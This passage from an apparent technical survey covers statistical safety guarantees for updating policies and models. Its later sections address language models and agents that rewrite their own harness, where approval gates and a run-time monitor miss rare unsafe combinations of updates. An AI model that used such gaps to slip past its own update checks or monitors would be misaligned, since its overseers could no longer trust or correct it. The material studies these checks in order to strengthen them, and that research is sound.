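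With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere. The margin m covers the remaining difference in cost, so a policy that passes in every model is also safe under the true dynamics. As data arrive, SBSRL clips each model's predictions to the current confidence bounds. If all the bounds hold at once, clipping never moves a model further from the true dynamics. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy in the set is safe in every episode.

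δ covers the whole run this simply only if the models come from a single draw. If an operator draws new models after each episode, every draw must include a close model. Vignola and colleagues show how to divide δ among the episodes in that case, which brings back the shrinking error levels of repeated tests.

SBSRL has the same reachability limit as SafeOpt. Its theorem guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal only among those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of policies that are safe with some margin.

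The proof can require an enormous number of models. If the state has four coordinates, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives almost 200 million even before it accounts for how close the best model must be. For episodes of 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin to 1 requires a model accurate to 0.000005 in each coordinate. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

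In two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five runs. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, a variant that replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in three runs. The theorem does not cover that variant, and it bounds only the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed d even when every premise holds.

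### Certificates compared with repeated tests

Clipping parameters to a certified box requires no new observations, however many updates there are, and the checks do not become stricter over time. By comparison, the twentieth safety test under the earlier schedule for an unknown number of updates needed 16,400 new observations.

However, certifying a set of policies in advance requires the operator to know much more than a safety test does. A safety test uses only a policy's results, so it works for a network of any size and needs no list of dangerous states or limit on how fast returns change. It can also be used to approve a distant policy, such as setting 10, if the operator has a safe source of data about it. The boxes certified in these studies cover only small networks or single layers of larger ones, and the growing sets rely on constants that few operators know.

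A certified set is therefore better used to exclude hazards that the operator can describe precisely, with safety tests checking performance inside the set. Wrongly approving an update could then lower the return but could not cause a violation that the certificate rules out. In Poisoned Apple, the certified box would keep the agent from choosing a poisoned apple on the source task, and a test comparing the updated policy with the original could detect the fall in reward.

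## Environments that change or react to the policy

Certified sets are safe only while the environment stays the same, and nearly all the other guarantees rely on the same assumption. If the environment changes after the data are collected, importance weighting estimates the candidate policy's return in the old environment.

New data can differ from old data in three ways:

- The new policy visits different states. Importance weights correct for this.
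- The environment drifts on its own, for example because a competitor opens or a patient's metabolism changes.
- The environment reacts to the deployed policy, as when customers who often see discounts start waiting for them.

Suppose a competitor of the shop starts offering free delivery, and the purchase rate after the shop's own free-delivery offer falls from 10% to 6%. The candidate with an estimated return of 0.085 now has a return of 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.057, which is below the floor of 0.060, so the guarantee about the floor no longer holds. But the baseline's return has also fallen, from 0.060 to 0.052, so the candidate is still the better policy.

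### Forecasting future returns

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) requires a new policy to do at least as well as a known safe baseline in a future episode, with probability 1 − δ. No algorithm can ensure this if the environment may change arbitrarily. Limiting the change in rewards and transition probabilities helps little. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −100 to 100, and a total change of 0.001 in the probabilities of the next state can move a policy's return by 9.9 per episode.

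Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's return follows a smooth curve over time, plus independent noise. Their method, SPIN, works as follows.

1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate what the policy would have earned in that episode.
2. Fit a curve made of sine and cosine waves to these estimates, and extend it into the future.
3. Measure the forecast's uncertainty with a "wild bootstrap", which flips the signs of the deviations from the curve at random, refits the curve, and repeats this many times.
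4. Deploy the candidate if the lower bound on its forecast exceeds the upper bound on the baseline's forecast. Otherwise run the baseline.

Suppose a candidate's estimated monthly returns are 0.085, 0.080, 0.075 and 0.070, while the baseline stays at 0.060. The candidate's average is 0.0775, so a test that ignores time may approve it. Extending a straight line through the four values gives 0.055 three months later, which is below the baseline.

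SPIN's approval of a policy lasts only until the next test. If that test fails, the algorithm in the paper's supplementary material returns to the baseline, even if a previously approved candidate was running.

The table shows how often each method deployed a policy worse than the baseline in a simulated recommender system with seasonal changes in users' interests. The target was 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
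|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and safety test (SPIN) | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

Ignoring drift was most dangerous when the drift was slow. Faster drift made past returns vary more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the test approved fewer candidates. SPIN's error rate exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. Its intervals are exact only in the limit of long records, and like Daedalus2 it reuses old test data. In a second simulation, which modeled insulin dosing for diabetes, the smoothness assumption did not hold exactly, but SPIN's error rate stayed near 5%.

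SPIN cannot predict sudden changes, such as damage to a robot. It also assumes that past actions do not influence the drift, so it does not cover environments that react to the policy. Its error level applies to each update separately, as in promise (a).

### Approving updates while the population shifts

The rules that prevented bio-creep in medical software, BAC and BABR, assume a constant patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops this assumption and replaces the limit on wrong approvals with a limit on average loss. The software may abstain from a prediction, for example by leaving the case to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss c. The method guarantees that the expected average loss over the whole period is at most c + ε.

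The method, L2A, runs several approval strategies side by side. One always abstains, one approves every update immediately, and others test each update first. After each batch of labelled data, L2A lowers the weight of strategies with high losses and deploys a weighted mixture. At a learning rate of 1.6, a strategy whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's in every batch has 4% of the other's weight after ten batches.

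The guarantee holds for any updates the developer proposes. It also holds if the population reacts to earlier approvals, provided that no shift raises any model's average loss by more than a known amount. L2A needs the true outcome of every case, so it does not cover software that predicts the effect of a treatment.

This guarantee resembles promise (e), with abstention as the baseline, so good months can offset bad ones. It is also loose, since ε was 0.6c in Feng's simulations, which allows an average loss 60% above that of always abstaining. The version of L2A with twelve strategies still matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulations. In one of them, the population shifted whenever a repeated t-test approved a new model, so the t-test kept approving models that then did worse than abstaining.

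On hospital records from 2009 to 2019, approving every retrained model gave an average loss of 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for L2A. L2A's protection was unnecessary on these records, but an operator could not have known that in advance.

### Retraining when the data react

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Repeated retraining chooses each new model to minimise the average loss on data collected after the previous model was deployed. A model is performatively stable if retraining on data collected after its own deployment returns the same model.

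Three constants determine whether retraining converges:

- s, the largest distance the data distribution moves per unit of change in θ
- b, the largest change in the loss's gradient per unit of change in the data or in θ
- m, the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ

If two models are a distance x apart, their data distributions differ by at most s · x, so the gradients differ by at most b · s · x. The curvature then limits the distance between the two retrained models to (s · b/m) · x. If s · b/m is below 1, each retraining brings the models closer together, and the sequence converges to a single stable point. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if this condition or either assumption about the loss does not hold.

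Suppose an app forecasts the number of cars on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast θ is high. With squared error, b/m = 1, so only s matters, and each retraining sets the forecast to the traffic just observed. The table compares a weak reaction (traffic is 120 − 0.5θ) with a strong reaction (traffic is 200 − 1.5θ). The stable forecast is 80 in both cases.

| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
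|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, s = 0.5 | 84 | 78 | 81 | 79.5 | 80.25 |
| Forecast, s = 1.5 | 84 | 74 | 89 | 66.5 | 100.25 |

### A stable point can be the worst choice

A stable traffic forecast is accurate, but a stable model does not always give good results. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest loss. In a version of its example, a company chooses a service level θ between 0 and 1. Its profit is θz − θ²/2, where z is customer loyalty, which settles at 0.8θ. The profit is then 0.3θ², so the best service level is 1 and the worst is 0.

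The company treats the loyalty it observes as fixed. The most profitable service level then appears to be θ = z, so each update cuts service by 20%.

| Update | Service level | Actual profit | Predicted profit after the next cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.123 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.079 | 0.084 |

Every cut lowers the profit but looks like an improvement on fresh data from the current policy, even with no sampling error. Promise (d) fails at each update although the safety test works as designed. A small trial would also make the cut look like an improvement if loyalty depends on the service most customers receive. The reaction is weak enough for retraining to converge, but the policy it converges to provides no service.

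### Reactions with sudden jumps

The convergence condition requires small changes in the model to have small effects. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this fails when people act on a cutoff. Suppose a school helps its students only if their predicted graduation rate is at most 50%, and all students graduate with help but none without it. A forecast of 0% leads to a graduation rate of 100%, and a forecast of 100% leads to a rate of 0%. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever, and no single forecast is stable.

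Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by using a mixture of models, from which the operator draws one at random for each use. A mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that any online algorithm whose average regret vanishes produces models that form a nearly stable mixture, no matter how the data react to the models.

In the school example, switching evenly between forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 is nearly stable, but half the groups get no help and fail. Always forecasting 0 would be less accurate, yet every student would graduate. Stability concerns the loss the operator chose to minimise, which may leave out what matters for safety.

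Earlier methods needed many deployments to find such a mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to about d · log(1/e) for convex losses, where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, ten parameters and an error of 0.001 require about 70 deployments instead of a million. The guarantee covers the final mixture and does not limit the loss of each model deployed along the way.

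### Policies that change their own environment

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extend the idea to policies that change both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. They prove that retraining converges if the learner adds a large enough penalty on the squared frequencies with which it visits each state and action.

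The required penalty weight can be very large. With 25 states, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.001 for both rewards and transitions, it must exceed 1.9 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the learner would almost ignore reward and spread its visits as evenly as possible. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines what stability is possible when there is no limit on how much the environment reacts to the policy. Mixtures of policies can always reach local stability, meaning no alternative has a positive average advantage in the states the deployed policies visit. Global stability also takes into account the states the alternative would visit, as the performance difference lemma does. Mandal constructs an environment where a locally stable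 mixture exists but every mixture is far from globally stable. The delivery robot had the same difficulty, because data from the left corridor revealed little about the blind corner on the right.

If the transition probabilities can vary only within a limited range, Mandal's algorithm approaches global stability but may leave a gap. Ignoring constants, for γ = 0.9 and a range of 0.01, the proof limits this gap to 9 on a scale of 10. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below about 0.09 if it is given only trajectories from the policies it deploys.

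An operator can instead look for the policy that performs best after the environment has reacted. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for this, which works if the environment reacts smoothly and weakly enough relative to a penalty that keeps the policy random. The method compares slightly altered policies, each in the environment it produces, so the operator has to deploy many variants before knowing how well they work.

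### A safe sequence under a limited reaction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, do protect every deployment, for systems with a single adjustable threshold. In their example, a bank automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk of default is below a cutoff, and sends the rest to human review. The loss is the share of all applicants who are accepted automatically and then default. A cutoff of zero accepts nobody and is therefore safe. The bank raises the cutoff in steps, and may move from u to u′ only if

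(loss of u′ on data collected at u) + (statistical margin) + τ · (u′ − u) ≤ limit.

The third term allows for the applicants' reaction, and τ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the loss to the cutoff. Suppose the limit is 0.30, the margin is 0.03 and τ = 1.4. If the bank moves the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.50 and the measured loss is 0.10, the total is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.27, so the bank may proceed. If it moves from 0.40 to 0.55 instead and the measured loss is 0.12, the total is 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.21 = 0.36, which exceeds the limit. After each step, the bank collects new data at the new cutoff, so the allowance only has to cover one step at a time.

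The statistical margin divides δ among the maximum number of steps, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every cutoff the bank deploys keeps the loss within the limit. In a credit simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for acceptance. The final loss stayed within the limit when τ was at least the true sensitivity, and also for some smaller values of τ.

In practice, it is hard to choose τ before anyone has seen the reaction. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough value. The proof does not hold if τ is too low, but setting it too high slows progress.

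### How long a certificate lasts

A known limit on how fast the environment can change also determines how long a certificate stays valid. In the shop's first update, the exact lower bound was 0.066 and the floor was 0.060. If the return can fall by at most 0.001 a month, the certificate is valid for six months. Renewing it requires new data and another share of the error budget.

Refusing all updates does not protect against drift. In Feng's experiment with online reviews, a model trained on data from January 2008 predicted star ratings with an average error that rose from 0.85 to 1.15 over a decade. A fixed floor can make this worse, because if a competitor pushes every policy's return below the floor, the safety test rejects all candidates, including those that would limit the damage.

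Reactions also take time. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models environments that depend on their own past as well as on the current policy. Suppose the company cuts service from 1 to 0.8, and loyalty closes 5% of the remaining gap to its new level each week. Profit stays above its old level of 0.300 for the first three weeks and then falls towards 0.192, so the company would approve the cut if it tested it for only three weeks.

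The same delay distorts comparisons with the baseline. The old profit of 0.300 is out of date once loyalty has fallen to 0.64, so the company has to run the baseline again. In the first days after restoring full service, the company would earn only 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14, less than the 0.192 it earns with reduced service, so the baseline looks worse until loyalty recovers. Under drift alone, SPIN can avoid the rerun by forecasting the baseline's return from other policies' data. When customers react, those data reflect their response to the other policies, so the company has to run the baseline until the reaction settles. The company could compare continuously by keeping the baseline permanently in one city, as long as customers there don't react to what it does elsewhere.

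## Repeated updates of language models and of agents that modify themselves

A developer can have a candidate language model answer stored prompts before releasing it, whereas a shop can't see how visitors react to a new policy until it runs that policy. Safety tests for language models therefore don't need importance weights, but they still need a measure of harm, fresh prompts, and an assumption about what users will ask later.

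### Testing one fine-tuned model for harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the split-and-test pattern to a model fine-tuned on human preferences. The method, HC-RLHF, uses pairs of responses that people have compared to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most a threshold, usually zero.

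HC-RLHF trains a candidate model for high reward while keeping its average cost, plus a deliberately wide margin for selection bias, below a threshold. The candidate then answers the test prompts and passes if the upper confidence bound on its average cost, at level 1 − δ, is at most the threshold. The bound comes from a t-test, so the guarantee is approximate. Suppose the threshold is 0, δ = 0.1, and the test responses have an average cost of −0.30 with a standard deviation of 8. The candidate passes with 4,000 responses, where the upper bound is −0.14, but fails with 1,000, where it is +0.02.

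In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one. In a second experiment, the threshold was lowered in steps from 0 to −12, with one trial per step. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at every step, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the margin or the test, failed to do so at −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

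The cost model in HC-RLHF learns only which of two responses is more harmful. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, so training does not determine the zero point. Safe RLHF had extra training terms that pushed the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF drops them, so an operator would have to calibrate the threshold separately. The constraint also applies to the average cost, so one response with a cost of +4 can be offset by another with a cost of −10.

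### When the approved model shapes the next round

The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment as before. Suppose a model has an average cost of −1 on ordinary prompts and +9 on risky prompts, which make up 5% of the total. Its overall average is −0.5, so it is safe. If users discover that the model answers risky prompts, and the share of these prompts rises to 15%, the average becomes +0.5 although the model has not changed. Prompts collected in the next round would reveal this, but only after the unsafe period had begun.

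Fresh prompts do not correct errors in the cost model, because the safety test uses the same cost model as training. Training rewards the candidate for responses with low estimated cost, including harmful responses whose cost is underestimated. If the developer retrains the cost model on the approved model's responses, a cost of zero may mean something different in the next round. A guarantee for many rounds also needs an error budget shared across those rounds.

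### Gains on failed tasks and losses elsewhere

Some agents improve by rewriting their harness (the prompts, tools and code through which the language model works) without changing the model itself. They usually do this in response to tasks they have failed, but a rewrite that fixes those failures may break something that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for approving such changes.

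Let Z be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails, and call the tasks it solves "retained". The change in expected score is then

J(candidate) − J(incumbent) = L + (1 − Z) · (average change on retained tasks),

where L is Z times the average change on failed tasks. An agent's success can vary from run to run, so a task it fails 30% of the time counts with weight 0.3 among the failed tasks and 0.7 among the retained ones.

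The two-gate rule sets a minimum τ for L and a maximum d for the average absolute change on retained tasks. It approves a candidate if

- the estimate of L is at least τ,
- the estimated average absolute change on retained tasks is at most d, and
- the guaranteed gain, Δ = τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z) · (d + e_D), is positive.

Here Z is the estimated failure rate, and e_L, e_Z and e_D are the margins of error for L, for Z and for the change on retained tasks, respectively. The formula for Δ assumes the worst case, in which the whole permitted change on retained tasks is a loss. The probability of approving a candidate whose true gain is below Δ is at most the error level chosen for that update.

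The test needs a second set of failures, separate from those used to write the candidate. After an approval, the operator must also replace the stored sample of tasks, because its labels describe the old agent.

### One update in numbers

Suppose an agent always fails the same 40% of its tasks and always solves the rest, so its score is 0.60. A candidate solves 70% of the failed tasks but fails 4% of the solved ones, so its score is 0.60 + 0.28 − 0.024 = 0.856. The operator has set τ = 0.25 and d = 0.05, and both estimates equal the true values.

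The margins below come from Cai and colleagues' formulas, with the sample sizes from one of their calculations: 1,000 failed tasks, a stored sample of 2,000 tasks, and 20,000 runs of each agent on every task evaluated. The error probabilities add up to about 11%.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Minimum gain on failed tasks, τ | 0.250 |
| Error in measuring that gain | −0.092 |
| Permitted change on retained tasks, 0.635 × 0.05 | −0.032 |
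| Error in measuring that change, 0.635 × 0.173 | −0.110 |
| Guaranteed gain, Δ | 0.016 |

The rule approves the candidate, but it guarantees only 0.016 of the 0.256 gain and requires 88 million runs. With 1,000 runs per task instead of 20,000, τ would have to exceed 0.416, which no candidate can reach when only 40% of tasks fail.

Much of this evaluation is needed because the change on retained tasks is measured as an absolute value. Two identical agents that each solve a task half the time will differ in half of all single comparisons, so distinguishing real change from chance takes many runs of every task. The paired Hoeffding test used earlier for safety tests avoids these repeated runs by averaging the signed differences. With independently drawn tasks, it would have a 90% chance of certifying the same gain of 0.016 from about 315 tasks, each run once per agent.

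The extra runs let the operator bound how much the agent's behaviour changed, but in this example the rule certifies only that the average change on retained tasks is at most 0.05 + 0.173, or about 0.22. The paired test seems the better choice for an operator who cares only about the overall score.

### Adding up the guaranteed gains

Suppose the operator applies the rule K times and the error levels of all K updates add up to at most δ. Cai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

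J(final agent) − J(first agent) ≥ the sum of Δ over all approved updates.

As in the error-budget theorem, the union bound covers all the updates, even though each agent writes its own successor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved update gains at least its Δ. Rejected candidates change nothing, so the gains add up. This result is stronger than promise (d) because it gives a lower bound on the improvement as well as its direction.

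The score may be an imperfect measure of usefulness. If it is within 0.01 of the true usefulness of every output, the operator has to subtract 0.02 from the guaranteed gain, which is more than the 0.016 gain guaranteed in the example. The deduction for a whole sequence of updates is also 0.02, because it applies to the first and last agents and not to each step.

When the mix of tasks drifts, the operator also subtracts the total variation distance between the mixes at successive steps, including steps where no update is approved. Suppose three approved updates in a run of ten steps have guaranteed gains of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If the mix shifts by 0.005 at each step, the deduction is 0.05 and a guaranteed gain of 0.01 remains. If it shifts by 0.01 at each step, the deduction is 0.10 and the theorem no longer rules out a fall in the score.

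If users change what they ask because the agent has changed, a guarantee for the new mix of tasks requires, before deployment, a limit on how much their requests will change. In the worked example, that limit would have to be below 0.016.

### The performance ceiling

The better the agent gets, the less room the rule has to approve anything. Cai and colleagues show that, when the error bounds hold, the rule can approve a candidate only if the incumbent's score is below

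1 − (1 − Z) · d − e,

where e combines the errors in measuring retained tasks and the failure rate. After the update in the example, Z is 0.144 and e is 0.104, so the ceiling is about 0.85. The agent's new score of 0.856 is already above it. Even a perfect successor would fail, because it could gain at most 0.144 on failed tasks, while τ would have to exceed 0.21. Perfect measurement would raise the ceiling only to about 0.95, since the rule would still count the permitted change of 0.05 as a loss.

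A second rule removes this part of the ceiling by subtracting the candidate's measured losses on retained tasks instead of the permitted maximum. In the example, it would have guaranteed a gain of 0.053. With enough data, it can approve any candidate whose gain on failed tasks outweighs its losses elsewhere, provided those losses stay within a set limit. But at the sample sizes above, it could not approve a perfect successor to the new agent either, because the rule's margins of error add up to 0.167.

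More data would help, but the amount needed grows quickly as the agent's score approaches 1. In the case that Cai and colleagues analyse, the number of failed tasks, the number of stored tasks and the number of runs per task each grow like 1/u², where u is the distance between the agent's score and 1. Total runs then grow like 1/u⁴, so halving the distance multiplies them by sixteen. They also prove that any valid procedure needs a number of runs that grows at least like 1/u in the worst case. This rate is much lower than 1/u⁴, so valid tests that need fewer runs may exist.

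An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, illustrates that a lack of evidence can stop progress. Three methods generated 288 candidate changes in total. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on retained ones. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target, but only two of the 288 passed validation, which used 48 tasks per setting. Further runs confirmed that at least one rejected candidate was a real improvement on the audit tasks.

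The experiment does not test the accumulation theorem. It did not follow a long sequence of updates, and its target guarantees improvement only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks, because 0.05 has to exceed (1 − Z) · 0.50. The theory also provides no guarantee about future candidates. Cai and colleagues construct two agents with the same successful first update, one of which can improve again while the other never produces another useful change.

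### Certificates for an agent that edits itself

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a complete system built around such gates. SEA keeps the language model fixed but can change the harness and how often it adds short strategy instructions, such as advice to make the smallest possible edit, to the prompt. For each decision, it produces a certificate that records whether the change was accepted and how much of the error budget was used.

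SEA's gate for harness edits runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matched random seeds. It computes a lower confidence bound on the gain that stays valid under repeated checking, then subtracts an allowance for how the edit itself may shift the data. SEA adopts the edit if the result is no further below zero than a set tolerance. If the operator sets the tolerance above zero, the certificate establishes only non-inferiority to the previous version, and the permitted losses can accumulate over successive edits, as in bio-creep.

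The evaluation used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. The control used the same surrounding program with SEA's algorithms switched off.

| Model | Solved by control | Solved with SEA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 34 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and one of the paper's comparisons suggests that chance could have a large effect. With only the harness gate switched on, GPT-5.5 solved 36 tasks, more than with the full system. But the gate had accepted no edits, so by Sengupta's account this run used the same configuration as the control. The two runs still differed by seven tasks, which is more than either reported gain.

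The gains also provide no evidence about the harness gate, because Sengupta switched it off in the full system to save time. One round of it took about 90 minutes, while the other scheduled controllers together took about 7. Sengupta attributes most of the improvement to learning which strategy instructions work and to searching for repairs using tests that the agent writes itself. A wrong repair can pass such tests, so the official tests determined the final scores.

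Sengupta leaves open whether the separate guarantees still hold when SEA combines them and the agent proposes its own edits. The error-budget theorem for Statistical Gödel Machines would cover dependent edits if each test were conditionally valid, but Sengupta does not show that SEA's gate meets that condition. The gate's allowance for shifting data depends on a sensitivity constant that the operator has to guess. The gate also uses earlier results to pick the tasks for each comparison, and the average gain on those tasks may differ from that on all tasks.

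### Changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

Suppose an update to an agent's instructions adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and an update to its memory adds the details of a bank account that the group may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a systematic search for such cases.

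They let established methods update an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, without any attacker. For each pair of updates to different components, they tested the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. A pair was eligible only if the original agent and both single-update versions were safe, and neither update alone made the agent less useful. They then did the same with sets of three updates, which were eligible only if every smaller combination was acceptable.

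| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs / eligible pairs | Unsafe triples / eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 / 157 (14.0%) | 15 / 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 / 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 / 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 / 578 (0.5%) |

These rates depend heavily on how each benchmark pairs updates with tasks, so they are not estimates of how often a deployed agent would fail. They show that approving each update separately against the original agent is not enough, and that checking every pair of updates can still miss a failure that occurs only with three.

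This does not contradict the theorems. The two-gate rule compares whole agents, so once the update about Bob is in place, the operator tests the memory update on the updated agent. That test could expose the failure, but testing the memory update on the original agent could not.

But the accumulation theorem covers only the average score that the operator measures, so the agent can make all the guaranteed gains and still become unsafe in some situations. If the score rewards completed requests regardless of who made them, giving Bob the money counts as a success. Even if the score penalises the transfer, the penalty may barely change the average. If the dangerous combination arises in one task out of 10,000, its effect on the average is at most 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of not including it. A limit on average change also protects small groups of tasks poorly. With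 d = 0.05, the agent could go from always solving to always failing a kind of task that makes up 5% of the retained ones.

An operator can apply the theory to a known hazard by measuring it directly. If a candidate commits no violation in 3,000 randomly drawn tasks, its violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This test needs its own share of the error budget and can still miss rarer violations.

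Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 stored items in each of three components, there are 9,200 combinations of items from two or three different components, and one new item adds 440. Zhang and colleagues therefore move part of the check to run time. Their monitor keeps a map of items that might interact dangerously and, before the agent acts, checks only the combinations in use. It reduced the rate of compositional failures to at most 1.27% on the three benchmarks while checking between 20% and 34% of proposed actions. The monitor can catch a combination that was not tested in validation. However, a language model helps decide which interactions go on the map, and the monitor may miss interactions missing from it.
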